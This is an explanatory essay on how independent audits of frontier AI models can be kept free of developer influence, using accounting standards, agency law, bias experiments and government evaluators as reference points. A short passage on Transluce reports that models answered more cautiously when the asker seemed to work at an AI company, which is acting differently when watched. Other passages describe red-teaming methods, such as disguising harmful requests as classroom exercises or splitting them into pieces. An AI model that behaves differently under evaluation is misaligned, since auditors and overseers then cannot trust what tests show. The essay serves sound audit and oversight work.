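# Audit independence for AI systems that the auditor must run and attack

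## What an independent audit is, and why auditing AI means running it

In an independent audit, an outsider with no stake in the result examines an organisation's records, systems or claims and gives other people an opinion they can rely on. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Shareholders and lenders cannot inspect the books themselves, so an accountant does it and reports whether the financial statements give a fair picture. Outside inspectors do comparable work on aircraft, food and electrical goods. Many researchers and policymakers now want the same for artificial intelligence, above all for the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. The main reason, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is that many of the facts that bear on the safety of these systems are confidential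 and take expertise to interpret, and the public has good grounds to doubt companies that grade themselves.

People still use the terms in this field loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures a property of a system or its maker, such as how well a model writes attack code, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit uses both to provide assurance that a claim is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Most outside work on AI so far has been evaluation. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing of the most advanced AI companies, in the full sense they give the term, did not yet exist, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of its weakest grade. In September 2026, the journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*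 that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit.

### The parties to an audit

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international accountancy standard for audit-like work on matters other than past financial results, sets out the roles in some detail. Under the standard, an auditor gathers evidence to raise the confidence of "intended users" in information for which someone else, the "responsible party", is accountable. For AI, the responsible party is usually the developer, here called the auditee. The intended users might be customers, insurers, regulators or the public.

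The standard also names an engaging party, the one who hires the auditor. The accountants' institute ICAEW explains that this can be either side, since a company may commission a report to reassure its customers, or the customers may commission one on the company. When the engaging party is not the party under examination, the auditor must be independent of the party under examination but need not be independent of the engaging party, according to the GAO, which audits the US federal government and writes the standards for public-sector auditors. For example, a legislature may send auditors into an executive agency as long as those auditors have no ties to the agency.

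Lawyers and economists call the parties to such arrangements principal and agent. An agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's direction. An estate agent selling a house, for example, acts for the seller, not the buyer. Computer scientists use "agent" to mean a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, writing code or running commands, with little supervision. An AI agent in this sense need not be anybody's agent in law. As an agent in the older sense, the auditor is in an awkward position, because the auditee often signs the contract and pays, while the people who most need the auditor's loyalty may have no contract with the auditor.

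### Independence and the threats to it

Professional codes divide independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's judgement had been compromised. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), states that "independence of mind is not enough". The second part exists because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. A tester who owns shares in a developer may be wholly uninfluenced by them, but readers of the report cannot know that, so the opinion is worth less to them.

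The code from the international ethics board for accountants (IESBA, 2021) sorts the dangers into five kinds, which it calls threats. The AI examples beside them are illustrations.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement | The evaluator earns most of its income from one developer |
| Self-review | The auditor misjudges earlier work of its own on which the new opinion depends | The evaluator helped to design a model's safeguards and now tests whether they hold |
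| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position until objectivity suffers | The evaluator argues for the developer in a lawsuit over a model, then audits that model |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | After a year at a desk in the developer's office, the evaluator is judging the work of friends |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The developer hints that a harsh report will cost the evaluator its access to the next model |

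An auditor who finds a threat at an unacceptable level has three options under the IESBA code: remove its cause, apply a safeguard (such as a review by somebody uninvolved), or turn down the work. Some threats have no adequate safeguard. For example, accountants may not hold a financial interest in a company they audit, however honest they are.

The GAO divides the threats differently, and two of its categories apply well to AI. One is bias, meaning political, ideological or social convictions strong enough to affect the result. Evaluators who took up the work out of either alarm or enthusiasm about AI face this threat. The other is undue influence. The GAO's examples include outside interference with the choice of procedures, unreasonable limits on the time allowed, and a threat to replace the auditor over the contents of a report. An AI developer can have this kind of influence without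 threatening anybody. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information, because they decide who gets access.

### Internal tests, contractors and third parties

Developers test their own models, and usually know them best. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA accepted that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and benefited from better access to the relevant material. It still thought them unlikely to be sufficient, since companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Miranda Bogen writes in *Assessing AI* (2025) that a company with full control over its own tests may also choose the methods most likely to make it look good, and that its lawyers may resist putting the results in writing.

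Hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit independent. Bogen distinguishes first-party assessment by the company itself, second-party assessment by a reviewer under contract to it, and third-party assessment by a more independent reviewer. Even a contractor with full control over its findings may soften them in the hope of more work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. METR, a research organisation that has tested models in partnership with leading developers, has said that nobody should mistake those partnerships for meaningful oversight.

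Bogen describes two audits in which outsiders checked a hiring-software company's claims about bias, and the terms of the second give readers far more reason to trust it. In the first, HireVue, which sold software for assessing job candidates on video, retained a firm called ORCAA. HireVue published the report but made readers accept a legal agreement before reading it, and the report did not disclose how far the company had influenced the wording. In the second, pymetrics let academic researchers publish their contract, audit protocol and budget. It paid their university through a research grant before the results were in, and gave up any right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars criticised this arrangement too, over apparent conflicts of interest.

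Journalists and academics avoid any relationship with the company when they test a public product without asking. Their work can be valuable, but the *Framework* does not count it as an audit, because it requires an audit to have formal access to the system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments more modestly, as a way to confirm or supplement internal work "where appropriate". A third-party audit needs both distance from the company and access that only the company can grant.

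### Why the auditor has to run the system

A company's accounts describe events that have already happened. The IAASB defines historical financial information as information about economic events in past periods, or conditions at past points in time. Invoices, bank statements and contracts exist before the auditor arrives. The auditor draws a sample, traces each item back to its source, and asks whether the totals could be wrong by an amount that matters. The auditor's choice of method does not change last year's transactions.

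An AI model has no equivalent record. It consists of billions of numbers, which its developer set by training it on data, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the model will do. It produces behaviour only when somebody gives it an input and a computer works out the response. A single response is limited evidence of how the model behaves. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a model may answer the same question in several ways because of an update, a changed setting or chance, so a pass last month does not guarantee how the system behaves now.

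Developers keep logs of past use, and an auditor could sample those much as an accountant samples invoices. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants something similar. He does not trust test environments on their own and thinks auditors should observe the model when it has no sign of being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the testing laboratory Transluce, was unconvinced by random sampling because it gives no warning of problems that have not yet occurred. His objection is strong, since logs contain only what past users happened to ask, and a model awaiting release has no public users. Transluce has also found a reason for Chiodo's distrust of test environments. It gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the person who seemed to be asking. Unlike a ledger, which is the same whoever reads it, the models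 answered somewhat more cautiously when that person appeared to work at an AI company, although the effects were small on average.

An AI model's worst behaviour also seldom appears unprompted. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, addresses part of this problem. A model may have abilities that it does not display under default settings, so testers must draw them out, a process called elicitation. To find the most a model can do, a tester may rewrite the prompt over successive runs until the model understands the task better or refuses it less often. Testers can also tune their method so closely to the test that the score overstates what the model can do.

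Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, goes beyond elicitation by looking for inputs that defeat the system's safeguards. A model that refuses a plain request for malicious code might supply it when the request is disguised as a classroom exercise or split into ten harmless-looking pieces. Financial audit has no close counterpart, because an accountant looks for fraud in the books but does not tempt the bookkeeper to commit it. Penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own computers, is more similar. Brundage and colleagues draw from it the lesson that testers should hunt creatively for unexpected failures and not merely work through a checklist.

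The contrast with accountancy has limits. Accountants also watch stocktakes and test a company's internal controls, and a full audit of an AI developer would include many documents, such as incident reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. But documents can't show how a model responds to an attack that nobody has tried.

### How much of the system the auditor can see

How thoroughly an outsider can test an AI system depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access, and its argument that black-box access is not enough has framed the question since. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), activations (the values passing through the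 network as it works) and gradients (which indicate how small changes would alter the result). It also allows fine-tuning, or further training. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers material such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

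Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and their guesses miss hidden triggers and unusual attacks. They also cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it, so they may be unable to tell whether the model itself is safe or the filters are blocking its unsafe behavior. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, testers can use gradients to search for attacks instead of relying on trial and error, and can fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their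 own case rests on a survey of techniques, not a trial of the same audit at different levels of access, so it shows that deeper access permits stronger tests but does not measure how many more faults an auditor would find. Brundage and colleagues reported that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only black-box access.

Deeper access does not spare the auditor from running the system, since gradient attacks and fine-tuning are themselves ways of running it. At any level, the auditor has to obtain several things from the company under examination:

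- An account that reaches the system, with usage limits loose enough for heavy testing. Stronger audits also need versions of the model without its safeguards, to show what could happen if those failed.
- Compute, meaning processor time, or the money to buy it. The institutes' network notes that third-party evaluators are often short of resources and must trade thoroughness against cost.
- Permission, because a deliberate attack on a system looks the same whether an auditor or a criminal carries it out.
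- Information about how the developer built and tested the system, and staff who can explain it. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."
- Time. Brundage and colleagues expect their lightest grade of audit to take from a few weeks to a small number of months, and the next grade to take months at least.

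## The requirement that an auditor serve no other principal

An auditor of an AI system depends on its developer for accounts, computing power, permission and time, but may still judge the system independently unless the developer can use these things to steer the audit. Nobody who would gain from a particular result must be able to direct the auditor's work, or make the auditor better or worse off because of it. Much of the reasoning behind this requirement comes from the law of agency and a US Supreme Court case about an oil company's tax papers.

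### The duty of loyalty

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the rules American courts apply, sets out what an agent owes its principal. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with their relationship. Section 8.03 forbids the agent to deal with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one, in a transaction connected with that relationship. For example, an estate agent working for a house buyer may not secretly act for the seller of the same house. Accepting a commission from the seller would also be a breach, because section 8.02 bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business.

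A principal can waive these duties. Under section 8.06, the agent must first disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, and the principal must consent to a specific act or a foreseeable type of act. This works for a house buyer, who can ask questions and walk away, but works badly for an audit, whose readers may be thousands of strangers. Readers who see a note disclosing the auditor's fee learn that a conflict exists, but they have not consented to it.

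Agency law applies to auditors only by analogy. DeMott (2007), in *Disloyal Agents*, points out that people use "agent" broadly for anyone who performs a service with some discretion, such as an architect or a garage mechanic, while the common law reserves it for someone with power to affect the principal's legal relations. An auditor cannot sign contracts for investors, and investors cannot give it orders. Taken literally, agency law may even treat the company as the principal, because the company hires the auditor and negotiates the terms. The auditor would then have to follow the company's lawful instructions, which is precisely what readers of the audit do not want.

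### The Arthur Young case

The U.S. Supreme Court considered whom an auditor serves in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The accounting firm Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. After a routine tax inspection found $7,830 in questionable payments, the tax authority opened a criminal investigation and demanded the firm's working papers. These included the auditors' view of which positions on the company's tax return were weakest. Amerada told the firm not to hand them over, and an appeals court protected the papers by analogy with the rule that shields a lawyer's preparation for a case.

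The justices unanimously rejected the comparison with lawyers, who are supposed to present the client's case in the best possible light. They reasoned that an auditor who certifies public accounts takes on a public responsibility beyond its employment by the client, and owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. The Court decided only whether the tax authority could see the papers. The statement about allegiance was part of its reasoning, and the Court did not set a general test of independence.

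The Court also noted that an auditor cannot give a clean opinion when a company's managers restrict what the auditor may examine. The auditor must instead qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one, and any of these warns investors that something may be wrong. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent, so a developer that keeps part of a system from its testers can still receive a reassuring report. The Court added in a footnote that accounts must be accurate and that the public must also perceive them as accurate. If investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate, the audit might lose all its value.

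### Four questions to ask of an auditor

The Court's principle defines where an auditor's loyalty lies but doesn't help an outsider check whether a particular auditor is free to act on it. An outsider can check this by asking, for each part of an audit, whether a party with a stake in the result can direct that part, or reward or punish the auditor for it. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Question | Direction | Reward or punishment |
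|---|---|---|
| Can the party influence the **scope**, meaning what the auditor examines? | The contract rules out tests of the model's knowledge of biological weapons | An evaluator who asks to see a second product loses its place in the next round |
| Can it influence the **methods**? | The developer picks the test questions or caps the number of attempts | The developer withdraws free computing credits after an attack succeeds |
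| Can it influence the **conclusions**? | The developer may rewrite the findings | The next contract depends on a mild verdict |
| Can it influence the **disclosure** of results? | The developer may veto publication | The developer bans the accounts of evaluators who publish |

A stake means an interest in one answer over another. Most customers and investors have none, because they want the audit to be right. A developer's rival has a stake just as the developer does, so an evaluator who took the rival's money to attack the developer's model would fail the independence requirement.

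The questions cover what a party is able to do, whether or not it has done it, because an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of more work leaves no incident for an outsider to find.

Many developers want the right to strike trade secrets or dangerous technical detail from a report. This right gives them partial control over disclosure, and how much that matters depends largely on who decides what counts as a secret. Under the exception in the pymetrics contract, for example, the company could not have changed the verdict, but it could have argued that an awkward fact was proprietary. A contract that sends such disputes to somebody outside the company makes it harder to withhold facts this way.

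An auditor can satisfy all four questions and still be a poor one, because of incompetence or strong convictions about AI. The questions cover only one kind of defect, which outsiders can check from contracts, budgets and published terms without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

### Everyone serves someone

One objection is that no evaluator could meet the requirement if independence meant having no principal at all. Evaluators have employers, donors and careers, and a university laboratory answers to whoever funds its grants.

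An auditor is supposed to have a principal, namely the people who rely on its opinion, and it may have more than one. The American Law Institute's rules let two or more people, as "coprincipals", appoint the same agent in the same matter. Suppose ten insurers jointly hire a laboratory to test a model whose failures they are thinking of covering. All ten want to know how likely the model is to fail, so the laboratory can serve them all without difficulty.

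The laboratory's duties conflict if it also works for the developer, which wants cheap insurance. An agent for both sides of a transaction must tell each side everything that would reasonably affect that side's judgement, but must not pass a principal's confidential information to others. Unless the developer consented, the laboratory would have to tell the insurers facts that it also had to keep confidential, and neither goodwill nor professional skill would resolve that conflict.

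This does not fully answer the objection, because the insurers are not neutral either. An unfavorable report would help them justify a higher premium. That hardly matters for the insurers' own decision, but members of the public should be warier of the same report. Whether an auditor is independent therefore depends on who relies on its report and for what.

### Whether an auditor paid by the client can be unbiased

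An auditor whom the auditee hires and can replace fails the question about conclusions, whatever its professional duties. In 1984, the Supreme Court reasoned that the auditor's duty to the public would by itself protect the integrity of the markets. A group of psychologists and business scholars has argued for decades that this confidence is misplaced. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an early statement of their view, called impartiality "impossible under current institutional arrangements".

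In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein told the US securities regulator that people with a stake in how information is read give more weight to whatever supports the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. They argued that better training and heavier penalties would therefore do little, because people cannot decide to stop doing something they don't know they are doing. Disclosing the conflict would not help much either, since the public also underestimates the bias. Companies hire and fire their own auditors, and Bazerman and Lowenstein thought only removing such conflicts would work. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process that produces this bias "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often do not know how compromised they have become.

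*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 139 working auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five short cases, each involving a choice that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The auditors then decided whether to accept the company's accounting. Those working for the company accepted it 29% of the time on average and those working for the investor 21%, a statistically significant difference (p = .037). The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also favored the company, though not significantly.

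Eight percentage points is more than it may seem, because the set-up was mild. The client was imaginary, and nobody had to meet it or justify an opinion to it. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

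In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an agent who advised on the price. The agents then gave the experimenters a valuation that neither buyer nor seller saw. Eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a $3 bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of that figure. Even so, the average valuation was $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

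Some of the agents had received a flat fee, others a share of the outcome, and others the chance of future business from their principal. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. In the third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their principals, from never meeting them to a few minutes of friendly conversation. The two sides' valuations still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and closeness had no significant effect on the gap. The agents realised that their roles had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment the sellers' agents thought their valuations were about $0.9 million too high, and the buyers' agents thought theirs were about $0.1 million too low.

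These results are good evidence that a sincere effort to be fair does not remove bias, but weaker evidence that paid auditing cannot work. The agents in the second and third experiments had openly taken one side before anyone asked them to be impartial, which professional codes treat as a separate threat. Only the first experiment involved auditors making audit decisions, and it had no correct answer to compare them with, so the group working for the investor may have been too strict. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud and that other scholars expect the threat of lawsuits to keep real auditors honest, but they reply that the pressure to please a client is immediate, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely.

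The Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma* also supports them on this point. It describes a quasi-experiment in which highly experienced auditors scrutinized aggressive accounting less when they were under pressure from the client or from their own firm. AI evaluation probably leaves even more room for this bias, because it has no rulebook as detailed as the one for company accounts. An evaluator often has to decide whether a half-useful answer about a toxin counts as dangerous help, or whether an attack that works once in fifty attempts is a failure of the safeguards.

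### Safeguards and grades

Professional codes are less strict, and rely on safeguards against all but a few threats to independence. There is a good practical case for this, because very few people know how to test an advanced AI model, and most of them have worked for, taken money from or shared an office with one of a handful of developers. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave the work largely to people who could not do it.

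The evidence on unconscious bias counts heavily against safeguards that ask a conflicted person to try harder. It counts much less against bringing in someone else, such as a second reviewer who has never dealt with the client, or against changing who chooses and pays the auditor, a reform that made pollution audits more accurate in a field experiment in Gujarat. The weak point in the codes is that the auditor usually decides for itself whether a threat is at an acceptable level, a judgment that Moore and colleagues' participants made poorly.

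Others would grade auditors' independence instead of declaring them independent or not, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for AI auditing. An evaluator that accepts free computing credits but publishes whatever it likes is more independent than one that needs the developer's approval for every report, and a single label such as "independent" hides the difference. But averaging the grades would be misleading, because high marks for scope and method don't help readers if the developer can suppress the report. A scheme that kept the four answers separate, and treated developer control over conclusions or publication as disqualifying, would avoid this problem and still tell readers about lesser dependences.

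### Government evaluators and their divided loyalties

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because government bodies in Britain and the United States also test leading models. Because taxpayers fund them, these bodies do not need to win a developer's next contract. But their governments also want domestic AI industries to prosper.

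The British evaluator, the AI Security Institute, was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when ministers changed its name from "AI Safety Institute" in February 2025. The department was also responsible for helping the technology sector to grow. On the day of the name change, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's models might improve public services. A ministry that wants the industry to expand and may become a customer has two reasons to prefer good news about Anthropic's models. This does not show that anyone softened a finding, but the institute's readers should want to know whether ministers can delay or edit its reports.

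The American body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

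One US government office both examines AI companies and promotes their interests abroad. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and works to secure US dominance of international standards.

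The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. That is far better access than most outside evaluators get. But because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can presumably decline to hand over its next model, which gives it some power over the scope of testing. NIST did not explain in the May announcement who controls publication.

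Officials above the centre have more direct means of influence. The centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently begun to receive informal reports from the centre's officials, requested by the White House or someone else in government, which raised concerns about independence. ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST is still taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance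 for measuring how much AI helps its users, but guidance on how to test does not replace test results.

How much these ties matter depends on what the centre is assessing. A government would suffer much of the harm if a model helped somebody make a chemical weapon, so it has a strong reason to want the truth about that risk. It has a more obvious interest in American models looking better than foreign ones. The centre works on both questions, and in 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A critical finding about an American developer deserves more weight because it goes against the centre's promotional role. Readers outside the United States may reasonably want a second opinion on its criticisms of a Chinese developer.

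Private companies can also influence a government evaluator's methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the centre and Scale AI developed DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test, under a joint research agreement. The government chose the subject, and Scale's policy chief said that analysis and policy decisions must remain with the government. But Scale also builds testing systems for private customers. If those customers include developers whose models DualChem will test, Scale has a second principal with an interest in how hard the questions are.

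Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, both sets a classified standard for AI models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, because their contracts restrict outside work and they take no money from the developers. This would separate the assessor from the industry and add a check on the NSA's judgement, but the assessor would still depend on the government, which sponsors the centres and would make the final decision.

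## The difference between running a system and working for its owner

Evaluators have to run a developer's model to test it, whoever pays them, and they often do so on computers the developer owns or rents. Running a model is an example of execution, which means carrying out a technical operation. This is different from service, which means work that advances another party's aims under that party's direction. Execution can look much like service to the developer, because the developer's own staff run similar tests with the same software. Accountants have long needed a similar distinction, because they too have to operate a company's procedures to test them.

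### Running a procedure to check it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, includes a method called reperformance in *AS 1105*, the main US standard on audit evidence. In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff carried out. For example, if a clerk compares every invoice with a delivery note before paying it, the auditor takes a sample of the invoices and compares them again.

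The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when auditors obtain it directly. Auditors cannot conclude that a control works just because the staff say so. Watching the staff also has limits, because people may work differently when watched. Repeating a clerk's work therefore gives an auditor some of the better evidence available, and nobody would consider the auditor an employee for doing it.

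An AI developer might report that its model refused 98% of 2,000 harmful requests. To reperform this test, an auditor would send the same requests to the same model, grade the answers and compare the two scores. In adversarial testing, the auditor also writes attacks that nobody at the company has tried. The case for direct evidence is at least as strong for these attacks, because the company has no earlier results for them.

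### When operating a system becomes a service

*§ 210.2–01* (2021), a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) usually called Rule 2-01, lists services that make an accountant no longer independent of a client. One of them is operating the client's information system. The ban applies only to non-audit services to the client, and it has an exception for when the audit will not examine the results of the service.

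Whether someone who runs a system is working for its owner depends on where the output goes and who wanted it. An accounting firm that runs a client's payroll every month produces figures that go into the client's books, so in the yearly audit it would be checking its own figures. An auditor who reruns the March payroll as a check may use the same software and follow the same steps, but the results go into the audit file, and the company's books are still based on the original run.

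Other services on the SEC's list have close parallels in AI:

- Accountants may not take over a client's internal audit of its accounts and financial controls. A firm that carries out a developer's own pre-release tests, because the developer is short of staff, is in much the same position.
- They may not perform an "ongoing monitoring function" for the client. A contractor that watches a chatbot's live traffic and flags dangerous users does this for a developer.
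- They may not originate the source data behind the client's accounts. The nearest equivalent is supplying the examples from which a model learns.

An accountant may, however, be an ordinary customer of the client. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can buy a standard account at the standard price without threatening its independence.

The list reflects four factors that the SEC considers first: whether a relationship or service gives the accountant a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, has the accountant audit its own work, makes it act as the client's manager or employee, or makes it the client's advocate. The SEC describes these factors as general guidance and considers all relevant circumstances.

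Rule 2-01 applies to accountants, and AI evaluators have no duty to follow it. Its details may also change. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in July 2026 that the agency might revisit its independence rules, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The four considerations are more useful for AI than the list of services, which the SEC wrote for audits of company accounts.

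### Four tests of a contract

Applied to AI testing, the SEC's considerations suggest four questions about any contract between a tester and a developer.

- Who sets the question? Employees work on the problems their employer chooses. If the developer alone decides which dangers to look for, the tester is doing the job of the developer's safety staff.
- Who can stop the work? Employers can also tell employees to drop a task, and a developer might want to do so just as the tests begin to go badly.
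- Who owns the results? A developer that owns them has bought a product, which it can use, sell or leave in a drawer.
- What is the work for, besides the opinion? The answer might be repairing the model, training the next one or winning customers. The tester then shares the developer's interest in the work succeeding, and may later have to judge what came of it.

These four questions are about whether the work is an audit at all, since a consultant who is free to choose any method and has a secure fee can still be working for the developer. The earlier questions about scope, methods, conclusions and disclosure are about whether someone with a stake in an audit can influence it.

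The question about purpose probably deserves the most weight, because it is the only one of the four that reliably reveals self-review. An auditor can choose the audit question, refuse to stop and own every result, and still be unfit to judge a safeguard it designed last year.

A second purpose can also be publicity. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release about its audit by ORCAA. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), the audit covered only a test for early-career candidates, and critics widely accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt. HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had published the report. ORCAA may have done the testing well, but HireVue had a use for the result that went beyond what the audit had examined.

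### Who takes instructions from whom

Three relations between an auditor, a developer and a model are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "principal" for more than one of them.

Running a developer's model does not put the auditor under the developer's direction. Similarly, a laboratory that crash-tests a car isn't working for the manufacturer merely because the manufacturer built it.

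When the developer's servers carry out the auditor's instructions, the auditor is doing the opposite of serving the developer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, relied on a similar arrangement to study pymetrics, the hiring-software company whose earlier audit Bogen described. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked the company to score each of them with 495 of its models. The researchers decided what to ask, even though the company ran the models. This arrangement gives weaker evidence than running the models oneself, because the researchers have to trust that the company did what they requested.

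A model under audit treats the auditor as a user whose instructions count. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. An auditor who types a test prompt into Claude is therefore one of its principals, alongside Anthropic. This does not mean the auditor works for Anthropic, just as two managers who share an assistant do not work for each other.

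The developer still has power over the auditor because it can close the auditor's account or switch off the server. That power may threaten the auditor's independence, but it does not make the testing a service to the developer.

### The same 10,000 prompts under four contracts

Suppose a testing firm writes 10,000 prompts designed to make a chatbot help with a cyberattack. It sends them all to one model within a week, and 300 succeed. The table describes four contracts under which the firm might do this. Someone who saw only the server logs could not tell which contract applied.

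| Contract | Who sets the question | Who can stop the work | Who owns the results | Purpose besides the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest audit, paid for by a charitable foundation | The firm | The foundation | The firm, which publishes them | None |
| Red-teaming for repairs | The developer | The developer | The developer | Fixing the model before release |
| Tests as training data | The developer | The developer | The developer | Teaching the next model |
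| Certification of safeguards that the firm helped to design | The developer and the firm | The developer | The developer, which shows the certificate to customers | Selling the product, and vindicating the firm's design |

Under the public-interest contract, the firm only runs the system and does not work for its developer. The developer may well read the published report and fix the 300 failures, which helps its business, but it did not direct the work.

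The firm starts working for the developer when it takes the repair contract, because the developer commissions the prompts to improve its own product. This work is legitimate, and developers should buy a lot of it, but the firm shouldn't describe the result as an independent audit.

The firm faces self-review at the *next* audit if it helped fix the weaknesses it found. For example, if it recommended a particular filter, adjusted its settings and confirmed that it worked, a later audit of the filter would be an audit of the firm's own advice. If it only handed over the 300 successful prompts, it designed nothing and did what financial auditors do when they tell clients about weaknesses in their controls. Its main problem is then that it has been the developer's paid contractor.

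The training-data contract makes the firm more involved in the product, because the developer trains its next model on the 10,000 prompts and the firm's grades of which answers were acceptable. The next auditor therefore has to examine the firm's judgement as well, and the firm would face two difficulties if it took on that audit itself.

One problem is that the model has already trained on the firm's original prompts. Suppose that those prompts now succeed only 10 times. The firm writes 10,000 new prompts and 80 of them succeed, while a rival firm's prompts succeed 250 times. The figure of 10 mostly reflects what the model learned from the original prompts. The figure of 80 may also be too low, because the firm's new prompts may share habits with the ones the model trained on.

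The other difficulty is that the firm may repeat its own grading mistakes. If it wrongly marked vague but useful answers as harmless, the model would have learned to give such answers, and the same graders, whether people or AI models, would pass them again. A higher score would then partly measure how well the model had learned to satisfy this firm's graders.

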